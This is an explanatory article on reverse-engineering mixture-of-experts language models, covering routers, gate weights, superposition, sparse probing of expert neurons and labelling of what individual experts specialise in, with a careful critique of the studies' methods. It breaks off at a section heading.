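# Mechanistic interpretability of mixture-of-experts language models

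## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what does reverse-engineering one require?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given input. In language models, the experts sit inside the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current chatbots, and the model selects experts anew for each token (a word or piece of a word) in almost every layer. Adding experts gives the model more parameters to store knowledge in, while the computation per token depends only on how many experts run. This design is now standard. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts at the time of writing.

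Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out what its internal parts compute and how those computations combine into behaviour, in enough detail to predict the effect of changing one part. Researchers developed most of its methods on dense models, in which every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of them.

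### The layer that experts replace

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This helps with reverse engineering because a researcher can examine how much each component contributed to the sum.

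Attention, the first of the two main components, moves information between positions. It is how the position of a pronoun can pick up information about a name twenty words earlier. The second component, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one per hidden unit or neuron, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each (ReLU, for instance, sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width:

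$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)$$

Experts replace this second component. Attention stays as it was, and every token still goes through it.

Some of the largest recent models have also altered the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream four times the usual width, with learned mixing between the four copies at each layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 selectively retrieves earlier layers' representations instead of adding them uniformly, according to Kimi (2026). The plain running sum describes the smaller open models used in most interpretability work, but analyses of these two models need to account for the changes.

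### Router, gate weights and a worked example

Take a layer with $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, each a small feed-forward network with its own weights. The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, sometimes with a bias $b_r$. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write the layer like this:

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad S = \text{TopK}(s, k)$$

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

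The scores $s_i$ are the router logits. Top-k routing selects the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest logits, and only these experts run. The gate weights $g_i$ are positive numbers computed from these experts' logits, and they sum to one. The layer's output $y$ is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by $g_i$.

Suppose there are four experts, $k = 2$, and the logits for some token are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 are selected, with gate weights $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}) = 0.622$ and 0.378. For simplicity, let experts 1, 2 and 3 output the single numbers 1, 0.5 and −2 instead of vectors. The layer then outputs 0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.811. Expert 3's output does not affect the result, even though its logit is only 0.1 below expert 2's.

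Models differ in how they convert logits to gate weights. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a router that first computes probabilities over all the routed experts and then keeps the highest. In the example, those probabilities are 0.453, 0.275, 0.249 and 0.023. If the layer rescales the two it keeps to sum to one, the common denominator cancels and the weights are again 0.622 and 0.378. If it uses them without rescaling, the output drops to 0.591, and the logits of experts that never ran now affect the size of the output because they are part of the denominator. Attributing an output to its causes therefore requires checking which version a model uses.

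According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3's router passes each logit through a sigmoid (a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), adds a correction bias specific to each expert, and selects the 16 of 896 experts with the highest totals. It then computes the gate weights from the sigmoid scores alone, without the bias.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Many models add one or two shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. The usual reason is that all tokens need some of the same processing, which each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. The layer's output is then the shared experts' outputs plus the gated sum of the selected routed experts' outputs.

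DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design that *VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) summarises, introduced shared experts together with smaller, more numerous experts. It starts from $n$ experts with $k$ active, splits each into $m$ narrower ones, and makes $k_s$ of these shared. The router then selects $mk - k_s$ of the remaining $mn - k_s$. The computation per token stays about the same, but the number of possible combinations grows. With 8 experts and 2 active, there are 28 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and one of the pieces is shared, the router picks 7 of 31, which gives about 2.6 million possible combinations.

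Load balancing is training pressure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Without it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts early on. Those experts get most of the training, improve, and receive still more tokens. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. *DeepSeek-V4* relies mainly on a bias for each expert that affects only selection. Training raises the bias when the expert is under-used and lowers it when the expert is over-used, in steps of 0.001. A slight penalty also discourages extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Kimi K3 derives the allocation from quantiles of the router scores.

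Yoon and colleagues stress that load balancing depends only on aggregate statistics. It carries no information about which expert would have been best for a given token. In the four-expert example, a balancing bias of 0.2 on expert 3 would lift it past expert 2, even though the token had not changed. This matters for interpretability because some apparent specialisation, or apparent lack of it, may be an artefact of load balancing.

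### Sizes

Each model has a total parameter count, which includes everything stored, and an active count, which includes only the parameters used for one token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mid-sized model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 routed experts of about 10 million parameters and one shared expert twice as large. The experts in all 23 layers total 29.8 billion parameters. A token uses six routed experts and the shared one in each layer, or 1.8 billion expert parameters.

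The table sets two of the largest open-weight models against four small ones that appear repeatedly in interpretability research.

| Model (developer) | Total / active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Shared | k/N | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8T / 104B | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% | *GC-MoE K3*, Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6T / 49B | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
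| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 30.5B / 3.3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% | Yoon and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (DeepSeek) | 16B / 2.4B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% | Yoon and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21B / 3.6B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% | Yoon and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 7B / 1.3B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% | Yoon and colleagues |

Amazon's Ergo, another large open-weight model, falls between the two groups, with a k/N of 3.1%. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reported that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and runs 8 of 256 routed experts plus one shared expert. The share of parameters in use is usually higher than the share of experts, because attention and shared experts always run. Kimi K3, for example, uses 1.8% of its routed experts per token but 3.7% of its parameters, based on the 104 billion active parameters given in *Kimi K3* (2026). The small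 models route much less sparsely than the large ones, so applying a finding about routing sparsity from OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b to a model at 2% is an extrapolation.

### One very wide layer, mostly switched off

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, use a piece of algebra that makes the whole design look less exotic. Write expert $i$ as $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} z^{(i)}$, where $z^{(i)} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} x)$ holds the activations of its $D$ hidden units, and set $g_i = 0$ for every expert outside $S$. A gate weight is a single number, so it can move past the matrix:

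$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} z^{(i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \left(g_i z^{(i)}\right) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}$ is all the experts' output matrices laid side by side, and $z$ is all the scaled activations stacked into one vector of length $ND$. The result is exactly a feed-forward layer with $ND$ hidden units. In the four-expert example, $z$ consists of $0.622\,z^{(1)}$, $0.378\,z^{(2)}$, and two blocks of zeros.

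In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each expert is 768 units wide (*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, 2026). Each layer has 128 experts, and therefore 98,304 hidden units. The eight selected experts contain 6,144 of these units, and the other 92,160 are exactly zero.

The algebra means that any method that treats a feed-forward layer as a list of neurons, each with an activation and an output direction, can at least be a starting point for analyzing a mixture of experts. But while a neuron's activation in a dense layer depends only on its own input weights within that layer, here it also depends on the gate weight, and therefore on how its expert's score compares with those of all the others. Yang and colleagues add that activations inside a running expert are still dense, and that training optimizes the router for performance, regardless of whether people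 can make sense of its choices.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

Interpretability researchers want to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in activation space. One feature might be "this text is in French", and another "this token is inside a quotation". Individual neurons are often the wrong thing to study, because a feature's direction can involve many neurons and need not line up with any of them.

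A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first two are both present at strength 1, each of their values is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works well as long as features rarely occur together, and most features of text are rare.

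A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A standard explanation is superposition, in which features without a neuron of their own are spread over several neurons, so each neuron serves several features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that sparse routing lowers the pressure for superposition, which could make neurons in mixture-of-experts models less polysemantic. The toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) provide some evidence for this hypothesis, though they are much simpler than language models such as Qwen3.

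A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition after the model's training is over. It takes an activation vector $a$, expands it into a much longer vector $f$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $a$ from that:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $f$; some versions replace the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries of $f$. Each column of $W_d$ is then a candidate feature direction, which a researcher interprets by reading the texts on which the corresponding entry of $f$ is active. Yang and colleagues point out that SAEs take a lot of compute to train and often leave some of a model's features unexplained.

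A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Because it approximates the computation between two points in the network, where an SAE describes what is present at one point, researchers can use it to trace which input features led to which output features. In a mixture-of-experts layer, that computation includes the router's selection, and a tiny change in the input can swap one expert for another.

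### A partition that needs explaining

A mixture-of-experts layer is divided into experts by design, whereas a dense feed-forward layer has no obvious internal boundaries. Researchers can see which experts ran for each token, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B this lets them set aside 94% of a layer's hidden units for that token before they start. If each expert also did one recognisable job, much of the reverse engineering would be done.

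The router's choice of experts makes reverse-engineering harder because it is a further computation to explain. The router's logits are a linear function of the residual stream, as Ye and colleagues emphasise, so the directions that can affect the choice are known exactly. But the values along those directions depend on earlier attention layers and earlier experts, which other routers selected in the same way. Explaining why a token reached a certain expert in layer 20 therefore means explaining what the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and why their experts were selected. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, with about 1.4 trillion possible combinations per layer. Nobody needs to examine them all, but an explanation that holds on one prompt may not hold on another that uses different experts.

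In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash of the token's ID determines the experts, so the choice needs no further explanation. Everywhere else, explaining the model's output requires explaining both the routing and what the selected experts do. It is an empirical question whether having less active computation to explain makes up for having to explain the routing too.

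## Are neurons inside experts easier to interpret than neurons in dense models?

In the main comparison so far, neurons inside experts appeared less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and the difference grew as routing became sparser. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, and toy models partly support it. But the comparison favors mixture-of-experts models in several ways unrelated to how polysemantic their neurons are, so the size of the real difference is unknown.

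### Why experts might need less superposition

In a dense layer, any feature can share neurons with any other, so one neuron may respond to both French text and closing brackets. If a router sends French text to one expert and closing brackets to another, the two features no longer have to share neurons. A neuron reserved for a rare feature also uses no computation on tokens where its expert is inactive. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* credits part of this argument to Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022 toy models are the standard account of superposition. They observed that splitting polysemantic neurons into dedicated ones becomes the best strategy when a network uses computation only on the features that are present.

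With enough experts, superposition could disappear. Suppose there are 100 features and at most five are ever present together. A model could then have a separate expert for every possible set of five, with one hidden unit per feature. But that would take about 75 million experts, and Kimi K3 has 896 per layer. Each expert in a real model has to handle many combinations of features, so some pressure for superposition remains.

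The argument also applies only to the hidden units inside experts. All experts write to the same residual stream, so features that don't share an expert can still interfere there.

### What happens in toy models

Marmik Chaudhari, Jeremi Nuer and Rome Thorstenson tested the idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by training very small autoencoders on synthetic data. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ independent features. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A router picks $k$ experts, and each one compresses the input into $m$ hidden units and tries to rebuild it:

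$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\left((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\right)$$

The model's output is the gated sum of these reconstructions. Column $W_i^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ uses for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the expert represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. To measure overlap, the team computed what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

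$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e \rVert^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e\right)^2}$$

$\hat{W}_i^e$ is $W_i^e$ scaled to length 1. For three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each has $D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. The expert then represents three features in two dimensions, or 1.5 features per dimension, and any ratio above 1 means superposition.

The team compared a dense model that had 20 hidden units and was trained on 100 features with three mixtures that divided the same 20 units among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, while the mixtures stayed closer to 1 and had fewer as the number of experts rose. Superposition evidently helped the dense model reconstruct its inputs, since its loss was lower than the mixtures' by about 0.03 to 0.08 at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed as experts were added.

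Two details weaken the link to routing sparsity. The team deliberately kept $k/N$ roughly constant: the three mixtures ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, which is between 20% and 25%. What changed was how many experts there were and how narrow they were. The measure itself may also have contributed to the trend. For a mixture, features per dimension is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

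where $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns. The team describes $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ is used and as its average gate weight. The probabilities sum to $k$, which makes the formula a proper average. Gate weights sum to 1, in which case the formula would give half the true value at $k = 2$ and a fifth of it at $k = 5$. If the team used gate weights, some of the decline comes from the division by $k$.

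Another experiment did vary $k/N$. Dense toy models undergo what Elhage and colleagues called phase changes: after a small change in a feature's importance or rarity, the model switches abruptly between ignoring the feature, giving it its own dimension and putting it in superposition. Chaudhari's team looked for these switches in models with two or three features and one or two hidden units per expert, with one expert active per input. For each setting, they trained ten models and kept the best. The abrupt switches appeared with a single expert, which is just a dense model. With two or three experts, most of the switches became gradual, and experts tended to represent features with less overlap. But each added expert also added hidden units. With two features and two one-unit experts, for example, there is a unit for each feature, so the model has less need for superposition.

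Even in toy models, experts are far from fully monosemantic. Researchers trained 100 models from random weights, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten hidden units. Of the 1,000 resulting experts, 461 represented no feature without overlap, and only 14 represented three or more that way. When the router initially assigned particular features to each expert, 335 experts still represented none without overlap. In a smaller setup where all features were equally important, experts put every feature in superposition.

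The study uses "monosemantic" more narrowly than most interpretability work, for features whose directions do not overlap, whether or not those directions line up with individual neurons. Nothing in the toy models favors such alignment. The reconstruction depends on the weights only through $(W^e)^\top W^e$, and rotating the hidden space by any rotation $R$ leaves this product unchanged, since $(RW^e)^\top(RW^e) = (W^e)^\top W^e$. A rotated expert, with each feature spread over all its neurons, therefore performs exactly as well. Experts in language models apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, which gives individual neurons a special status that the toy units lack. The toy models are thus a reason to expect less overlap inside real experts, but they provide no basis for predictions about single neurons. They also leave out attention, multiple layers and correlated features, and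 the team calls the transfer to real models uncertain.

### Probing real models one neuron at a time

Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee at the University of Hamburg took the question to language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They used sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a concept from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model represents the concept in one place. If the probe needs dozens, the concept is spread out. The number of neurons is usually called $k$, but since $k$ already stands for the number of active experts, call it $q$. The procedure went as follows:

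1. For one concept, such as "this token is a noun", the team collected 5,000 tokens, half of them nouns.
2. They ran the model and recorded the activations of its feed-forward neurons. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it.
3. They ranked the neurons in each dense layer, or in each expert, by the difference between their average activation on nouns and on other tokens.
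4. They trained a logistic regression on the top $q$ neurons, using 75% of the tokens, and scored it on the remaining 25%.
5. They repeated this for every layer, every expert and seven values of $q$ from 1 to 64, then reported the score from the best layer, which in a mixture of experts means the best expert.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The team tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX, 20 properties of code and 10 properties of the text itself, such as whether a token contains a digit. Most of these concepts are shallow, and the team used regular expressions to identify all of them except the parts of speech.

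The mixture-of-experts models scored higher in every pairing and in all four categories, and the gap was widest at $q = 1$. Adding neurons helped the dense models much more, as one would expect if their concepts were spread over several neurons. Scores also varied less across concepts in the mixture-of-experts models.

The team published the scores only as curves, so exact differences are hard to state. The axis of the main comparison is marked from 0.80 to 1.00, so on average even a single dense neuron detected these concepts fairly well, and the architectures differed by at most about 0.2. Scores for individual concepts ranged more widely, from around 0.6 to 1.0.

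A neuron can also score high at $q = 1$ without being monosemantic, because the score only measures how well the neuron separates one concept from the other tokens in the sample. Suppose a neuron is active on all 100 nouns in a sample and also on closing brackets, which make up 5 of the 100 other tokens. Its precision is 100/105 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.98, yet it responds to two unrelated things. The probes measure how concentrated a concept is, so finding out what else a neuron responds to would take a different test, such as reading a broad sample of the texts that activate it.

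### Thousands of probes against a few dozen

The team's method of choosing the best probe gives mixtures of experts many more chances to score well than dense models. For each concept and value of $q$, a dense model gets one probe per layer, while a mixture of experts gets one per expert in every layer. *The Expert Strikes Back* does not report the number of probes, but it can be calculated from the layer counts, expert counts and expert widths that the paper lists. The table assumes that every layer of the mixtures contains experts.

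| Mixture of experts | k/N | Probes | Neurons | Dense model | Probes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 | 4.7M | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.35M |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.2% | 3,055 | 4.7M | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.23M |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9.1% | 1,848 | 2.8M | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.23M |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0M | OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.13M |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 2.2M | Ministral-3-3B | 26 | 0.24M |
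| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7M | pythia-12b | 36 | 0.74M |

Some of this advantage is legitimate. If a model has 13 times as many neurons and one of them tracks nouns cleanly, a researcher can use that neuron. But picking the best of thousands of scores also favors neurons that scored well by chance, particularly when each score is based on few tokens. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens on average, which leaves 78 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

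To see how much this could matter, suppose that the best neuron in every expert and every dense layer had a true accuracy of 90%, and that all the scores were independent. Each neuron would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting all 78 tokens right. With 6,144 experts, there would be roughly an 80% chance that at least one scored 100%, while the best of 36 dense layers would score about 92%. The mixture would appear to be ahead by eight points even though the two models were equally interpretable. Real scores are neither equal nor independent, so this is not an estimate of the actual bias, but it is large compared with the reported differences. The team describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the best expert. Using one would have removed the effect.

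### Tokens the router has already sorted

The probes for an expert see only the tokens that the router sent to it. The team argues that this measures what an expert represents within its own part of the computation, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. It is reasonable to ask what a neuron means when its expert is active, but this method gives the two architectures different tasks. A dense neuron that detects nouns, for example, has to pick them out of all the tokens in the sample, not just those a router selected.

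Suppose an expert receives 300 of the 5,000 tokens, and 250 of these are nouns. A probe that always predicts "noun", regardless of neuron activations, has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.91. On the original balanced sample, the same probe scores 0.67. Choosing the best expert favours experts with lopsided samples like this one, where a high score may reflect how the router sorts tokens more than any neuron's selectivity. The published description of the method includes neither rebalancing after the filter nor an always-yes baseline. The filter could also make the task harder, for instance by removing the easy negatives and leaving only non-nouns that resemble nouns.

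Recall within an expert also covers only the tokens routed to it. If one neuron in this expert picks out all 250 nouns without error, its recall and F1 are both 1.0. But the full sample had 2,500 nouns, and the router sent 2,250 of them to other experts. As a detector of nouns in the whole model, the neuron has a recall of 10% and an F1 of 0.18. Someone who wanted to monitor or remove a concept would have to find the matching neurons in many other experts.

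The appendix of *The Expert Strikes Back* suggests that several experts in a layer often encode the same concept. For each concept and layer, it counts the experts with a probe within 95% of the best one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the count reached about 40 of the layer's 128 experts for some concepts. This fits poorly with the idea that the router divides features among experts. For simple concepts like these, many experts seem to have their own copy, so a concept that a dense layer spreads over several neurons may be spread over several experts instead. Alternatively, high scores may just be easy to get on filtered samples.

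### What the OLMo comparison settles

Most of the pairings match models by active parameters, so the mixture has several times as many parameters in total. This is the most obvious objection to the result, so the team compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer. Both have about 7 billion parameters in total, but the dense model uses about seven times as many per token. OLMoE still did better, so neither a larger total parameter count nor more computation per token can explain its lead.

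The comparison does much less to address the other problems. OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons, roughly 3 times as many as OLMo-7B's 352,000 feed-forward neurons, whereas the imbalance in the other pairs ranges from 5 to 20 times. But the selection effect remains, because the probe counts are 1,024 for OLMoE and 32 for OLMo-7B. The routing filter also applies as before.

The comparison only partly controls for training. The models share a developer and a general recipe, but *OLMoE*, the report on the sparse model, describes 5 trillion training tokens and a dataset of its own. The Hamburg team does not give the corresponding figures for OLMo-7B or argue that they match. More training could make neurons less polysemantic whatever the architecture. The team nevertheless takes the comparison as strong evidence that sparse routing, rather than raw capacity, is the main cause of reduced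 polysemanticity. The comparison does count against raw capacity, but training differences and the measurement itself could also explain the result.

A better matched pair may already exist. The training log *MoE vs Dense 1b* describes a model with OLMoE's configuration of 8 active experts out of 64 and a dense model with the same number of active parameters, about 1 billion. Both were trained on 2 trillion tokens. Probing these two would largely remove differences in data, but their total parameter counts would again differ. The mixture-of-experts model also performed better, which might by itself make its neurons cleaner.

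### Does sparser routing make neurons cleaner?

Among the six mixture-of-experts models, F1 scores were higher at lower $k/N$, the fraction of experts run. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128, but still above its own dense counterpart. The F1 axis is marked from 0.90 to 1.00, so the whole trend falls within about 0.1.

Three confounds would make scores rise as $k/N$ falls, even if the neurons themselves were no cleaner. The number of probes falls at every step down the table, from 6,144 for Qwen3 to 256 for Mixtral, while $k/N$ rises or stays about level. Sparser routing also leaves fewer test tokens per expert, an average of 78 in Qwen3 against 312 in Mixtral, and can make the samples more lopsided. The models differ in many ways besides routing. Mixtral's experts are 14,336 units wide and Qwen3's are 768, and the team had to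 compress Mixtral's weights to 8 bits to run it.

The preprint of *The Expert Strikes Back* called polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity", but the conference version is somewhat more cautious and describes "a systematic relationship". Both suggest that the trend towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic, and that the next generation may be "inherently transparent by design". The sparsest models tested run about 6% of their experts per token, but the largest open models run under 2%, so applying the claim to them means extrapolating from six data points. The team also says that some superposition probably remains inside experts, and that there could be more between them. The neuron results are part of the team's reason for going on to label whole experts in plain language.

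Simple controls could show how much of the advantage is real. Running the same search with shuffled concept labels would give the score that selection and unbalanced samples produce alone. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect of lucky selection. The most informative control would be to split each dense layer into blocks as narrow as an expert and give each block the tokens that a real router sends to one expert. If dense neurons still scored lower with these controls, that would be good evidence that training with sparse routing changes what individual neurons represent.

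## What does a single expert specialise in?

An expert's strongest outputs often fit a short description, such as "closes brackets in LaTeX", but the full range of tokens the router sends to it usually doesn't. Much of the disagreement about expert specialisation comes from studies that measure one and draw conclusions about the other, although one real conflict remains.

### Topics or tokens?

The oldest answer is that each expert specialises in a subject, such as code or biology. Early multilingual mixtures seemed to work this way, with some experts mainly processing particular languages. DeepSeekMoE was designed to encourage such specialisation in its routed experts by having shared experts handle the processing that all text needs. *OLMoE* and the technical report on DeepSeek-V3 later compared how often each expert ran on text from different sources. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) write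 in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that such comparisons usually show that text from different domains tends to activate markedly different sets of experts.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites work in which models kept most of their coding ability after losing half their experts, and other work in which removing a few experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. The paper points out that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but the same expert may also do many other things.

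Two reports from 2024 concluded instead that experts respond to tokens and syntax. Mixtral's developers compared routing across ArXiv, GitHub, PubMed and other sources in the Pile, a large collection of text. Routing hardly differed between sources, and they concluded that it followed syntax more than topic. According to the OpenMoE report, a token goes to much the same experts regardless of context. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that both findings partly reflect the models' training. Mixtral probably started from copies of a dense model's layers, and they think OpenMoE was undertrained.

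Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. An expert that handled only GitHub code would have a high ratio for GitHub and ratios near zero for the other sources. A few experts had sharp peaks on GitHub or ArXiv, but most ratios in the three layers tested were close to 1. This is good evidence that experts don't generally specialise by data source, though they could still specialise in domains that span several sources.

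The evidence that experts specialise in particular tokens is stronger, but mainly in early layers. In the same study, a simple lookup table predicted each expert's selection from the current token alone. Its average F1 was 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 0.47 in layer 4 to 0.30 in layer 12, where always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22. Xi Wang and colleagues saw the same decline when they compared the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later layers.

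### Labelling experts by what they write

The Hamburg team whose neuron probes were described in the previous section also labelled whole experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts perform fine-grained tasks, rather than acting as domain specialists or token processors. On this view, a task may be confined to one domain without covering all of it.

To label an expert, the team needed texts on which it was highly active. A high gate weight is not enough, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero. They therefore measured how much the expert added to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. The pipeline had four steps:

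1. The team ran each model on 2 million tokens from the Pile, in random snippets of 32 tokens, or about 62,500 snippets.
2. They scored each snippet by the expert's largest contribution at any one token, and kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets for each expert.
3. They gave 20 of these to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the three vocabulary tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak. The model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.
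4. They then gave the label to a scorer, also Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with 10 of the remaining top snippets and 10 snippets from other experts in the same layer. The scorer judged which snippets fitted the label.

The logit lens shows which next tokens an expert promotes by multiplying the expert's output by the model's unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The results are noisy in early layers because representations there don't yet correspond closely to output tokens.

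The team labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in all. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and the Qwen3 labels often scored above 0.9.

The labels fell into four rough groups. Morphological experts complete words from fragments, such as an expert in OLMoE's layer 1 that responds to chemical suffixes like "-amine". Syntactic experts continue grammatical structures, such as those after "and" or "or". Semantic experts come closest to the old idea of a domain specialist, and one in OLMoE's layer 4 works mostly on patents and legal documents. Operational experts enforce formatting. Some experts are extremely narrow, including one in Qwen3's layer 44 whose label concerns the administrative geography of Iran.

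### Two experts in detail

Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE activates on dense LaTeX mathematics. Its contributions are largest on indexed variables and single letters such as C, k and H, and it promotes closing braces. The scorer used the label to classify all 20 test snippets correctly (F1 of 1.0).

Expert 59 in layer 14 is labelled as predicting the mechanics, statistics and character classes of role-playing games, with an F1 of 0.82. It mostly receives ordinary connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it promotes much more specific tokens, such as "raid", "spell", "class" and "CR", an abbreviation from the games' rules. After "Frost DKs and", in a list of character types, it promotes the names of other types.

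To measure this difference between input and output, the team grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The input score uses the tokens routed to the expert, and the output score uses the tokens it promotes. The table also includes a third expert, which handles fragments of Asian and African names.

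| Expert in OLMoE-1B-7B | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 (LaTeX brackets) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 (role-playing games) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 (name fragments) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive an ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual one, so a study of routing alone would miss most of what is distinctive about them. The name expert receives an unusual mix and promotes an ordinary one. The input score ignores context and counts an "and" in a discussion of game rules the same as any other "and", so the router may have selected tokens by context even when the score is low.

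In OLMoE's late layers, output scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the team takes as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Part of that rise comes from the measure itself. Merging clusters can never increase the divergence between two distributions, so finer clusters will nearly always give higher scores. The increase does show that broad topics don't capture everything an expert promotes, but this would be true of almost any expert.

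### Do the labels predict what an expert does?

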